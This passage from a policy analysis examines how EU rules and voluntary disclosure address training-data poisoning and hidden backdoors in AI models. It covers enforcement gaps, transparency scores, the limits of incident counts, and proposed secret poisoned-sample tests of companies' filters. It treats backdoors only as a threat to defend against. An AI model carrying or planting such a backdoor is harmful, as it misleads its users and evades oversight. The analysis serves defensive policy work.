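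In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their security practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter suggests that enforcement had not yet gone much beyond questions.

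Poisoning will be harder to police than these hacks. An organisation can complain if an agent breaks into its systems, but nobody outside a company knows when it has skipped a check of its training data. Shen and colleagues expect that workers or suppliers who know the truth may have to challenge false statements about data. The AI Office has opened a whistleblowing tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, which could help.

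The EU's AI Office may also run out of time to impose a fine. Draft rules would give it five years, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. This helps only if somebody already suspects the company, and a well-hidden backdoor may not raise suspicion.

### What companies disclose without being forced

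*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an academic scorecard of how much AI companies reveal about their models. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, 20 of which concern how they acquire and process training data and what it contains. The average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about.

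The fall partly reflects changes in the index. The researchers revised the items and added companies that disclose little, including xAI and Alibaba. But most of the companies they had already scored in 2024 did worse. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped publishing facts they used to disclose, which a change in scoring can't explain.

The results give some support to the view that market pressure makes developers more transparent. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers can ask questions before signing a contract, and these companies seem to have found it worthwhile to answer. The largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. They don't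 expect market forces to bring improvement on many of the subjects that developers disclose least about.

The index and the Dublin lab's list show how differently voluntary and compulsory disclosure can work. IBM has four models on the list of missing European summaries, and Writer has two. They may have published similar information elsewhere, but apparently not in the form the law requires. xAI scored 14 on the index, tied with Midjourney for last, yet its European summaries were graded more useful than any of Anthropic's. A law with fines at least got xAI to publish summaries, while a public ranking had little visible effect on it.

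Signing the European code of practice seems to make little difference to what companies reveal about training data. Its signatories scored slightly higher on the index than other companies, but most of their advantage came from subjects such as usage policies. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found the same pattern and warns public buyers not to treat a signature as a sign of thorough documentation. Companies choose whether to sign, so even this small advantage may have existed before they signed. Both studies examined only what companies disclose, and a signatory might check its data carefully without describing the checks.

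Documentation is also patchy among the many smaller developers who share models online. Blankvoort and colleagues cite research finding that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, had a model card, which describes the model and how its developer made it. Writing a card takes less work than signing a model or compiling a bill of materials, so those measures are probably rarer still. Counting signed models would overstate the protection, because a signature helps only the people who check it.

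### Why incident counts cannot settle the matter

The test of any rule is whether fewer people use compromised models. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) records 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, the most in any year. That total covers incidents of every kind, so it can't show whether poisoning is becoming more common. Banerjee and Aarne's main example of a real attack is DeepSeek R1, and the evidence for that case is weak.

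A separate count of poisoning cases would still be hard to interpret, because

$$\text{reported cases} = \text{actual compromises} \times \text{share discovered}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers compromise 20 models a year and people discover 10% of the compromises, or two. If a new law halved the number of compromises and doubled the share discovered, the number discovered would still be two, even though the law had worked well. If the law only improved detection, the number discovered would rise and the law might look harmful.

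Counting is also harder than for ordinary software, because a planted behaviour can look like an accident of training.

The effect of rules that cover only the largest developers is also hard to measure, because there are so few of them. Suppose such rules apply to 15 companies, each with a 2% chance of a compromise in any year. Together they would have about one compromise every three years. If the rules halved the risk, they would have one every six or seven years. Even if every compromise came to light, researchers would need more than a century of records to be confident of the difference.

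Without a reliable count of poisoning attacks, opponents of regulation can't infer that attacks are rare from how few are known, and supporters can't show that any duty has prevented one. A signatory to the European code with no known incidents may have good defences, or it may have missed an attack.

### Should the duties be binding?

People who favour binding duties argue that buyers won't pay extra for integrity they can't see. Banerjee and Aarne accept most of this argument but still recommend voluntary standards. They limit their proposals to the most advanced models, partly to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs.

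The rise in European summaries from five to 80 is the best evidence that compulsion matters. A legal duty existed throughout, so the rise also suggests that a duty achieves little without enforcement. In the open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups similarly point out that the most demanding European duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to develop the ability to verify those declarations.

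Opponents say that methods for finding poison are too immature for a law to require them, and that companies will respond with paperwork. The poor grades support them, as does the record of disclosure rules in other fields. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 such policies that found disclosures were often ineffective because the information was poor or companies exploited loopholes. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that lists of data sources won't make companies accountable while the practices and reasoning behind their datasets stay hidden. For poisoning, those practices would include how a company checked its data and what it decided to ignore.

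But immature methods don't explain the vague summaries. The companies chose not to publish facts that they know or could easily look up, such as which version of Common Crawl they used or what their crawler is called.

The incentives make that choice understandable. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion believes that a complete summary would cost it €30 million in lost competitive advantage. The maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, is €300 million, so full disclosure is financially worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that fine by more than ten percentage points. A company that has already published a vague summary may well think its risk of the fine is below 10%. The Commission could raise that perceived risk by rejecting a few vague summaries.

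The objection that tests are immature is also weak against requirements to keep dated logs, control who can change the data and record which datasets went into each model, because engineers already know how to do all three.

Some binding duties would slow development more than others. Naming a crawler takes almost no time, whereas Liu and Sharma's signed record of every update could add up to 19 days to a 100-day training run. A company racing its competitors would have good reason to resist keeping such a record, particularly if they didn't have to keep one. A rule that bound all of them would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, although the extra time and computing would still cost money.

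Developers have released models frequently since the duties began, which is weak evidence that disclosure isn't a serious burden. Anthropic alone has published summaries for at least nine models or pairs of models. But this doesn't show much about more demanding duties, such as letting outsiders repeat part of the training.

Regulators could learn more by measuring defences directly than by waiting for incidents. If the AI Office had companies test their filters every year with planted poisoned samples, it would see whether companies under a binding duty were getting better at finding poison, at least of the kinds tested. Companies would prepare for the test, so an outside body should choose the samples and keep them secret until then.
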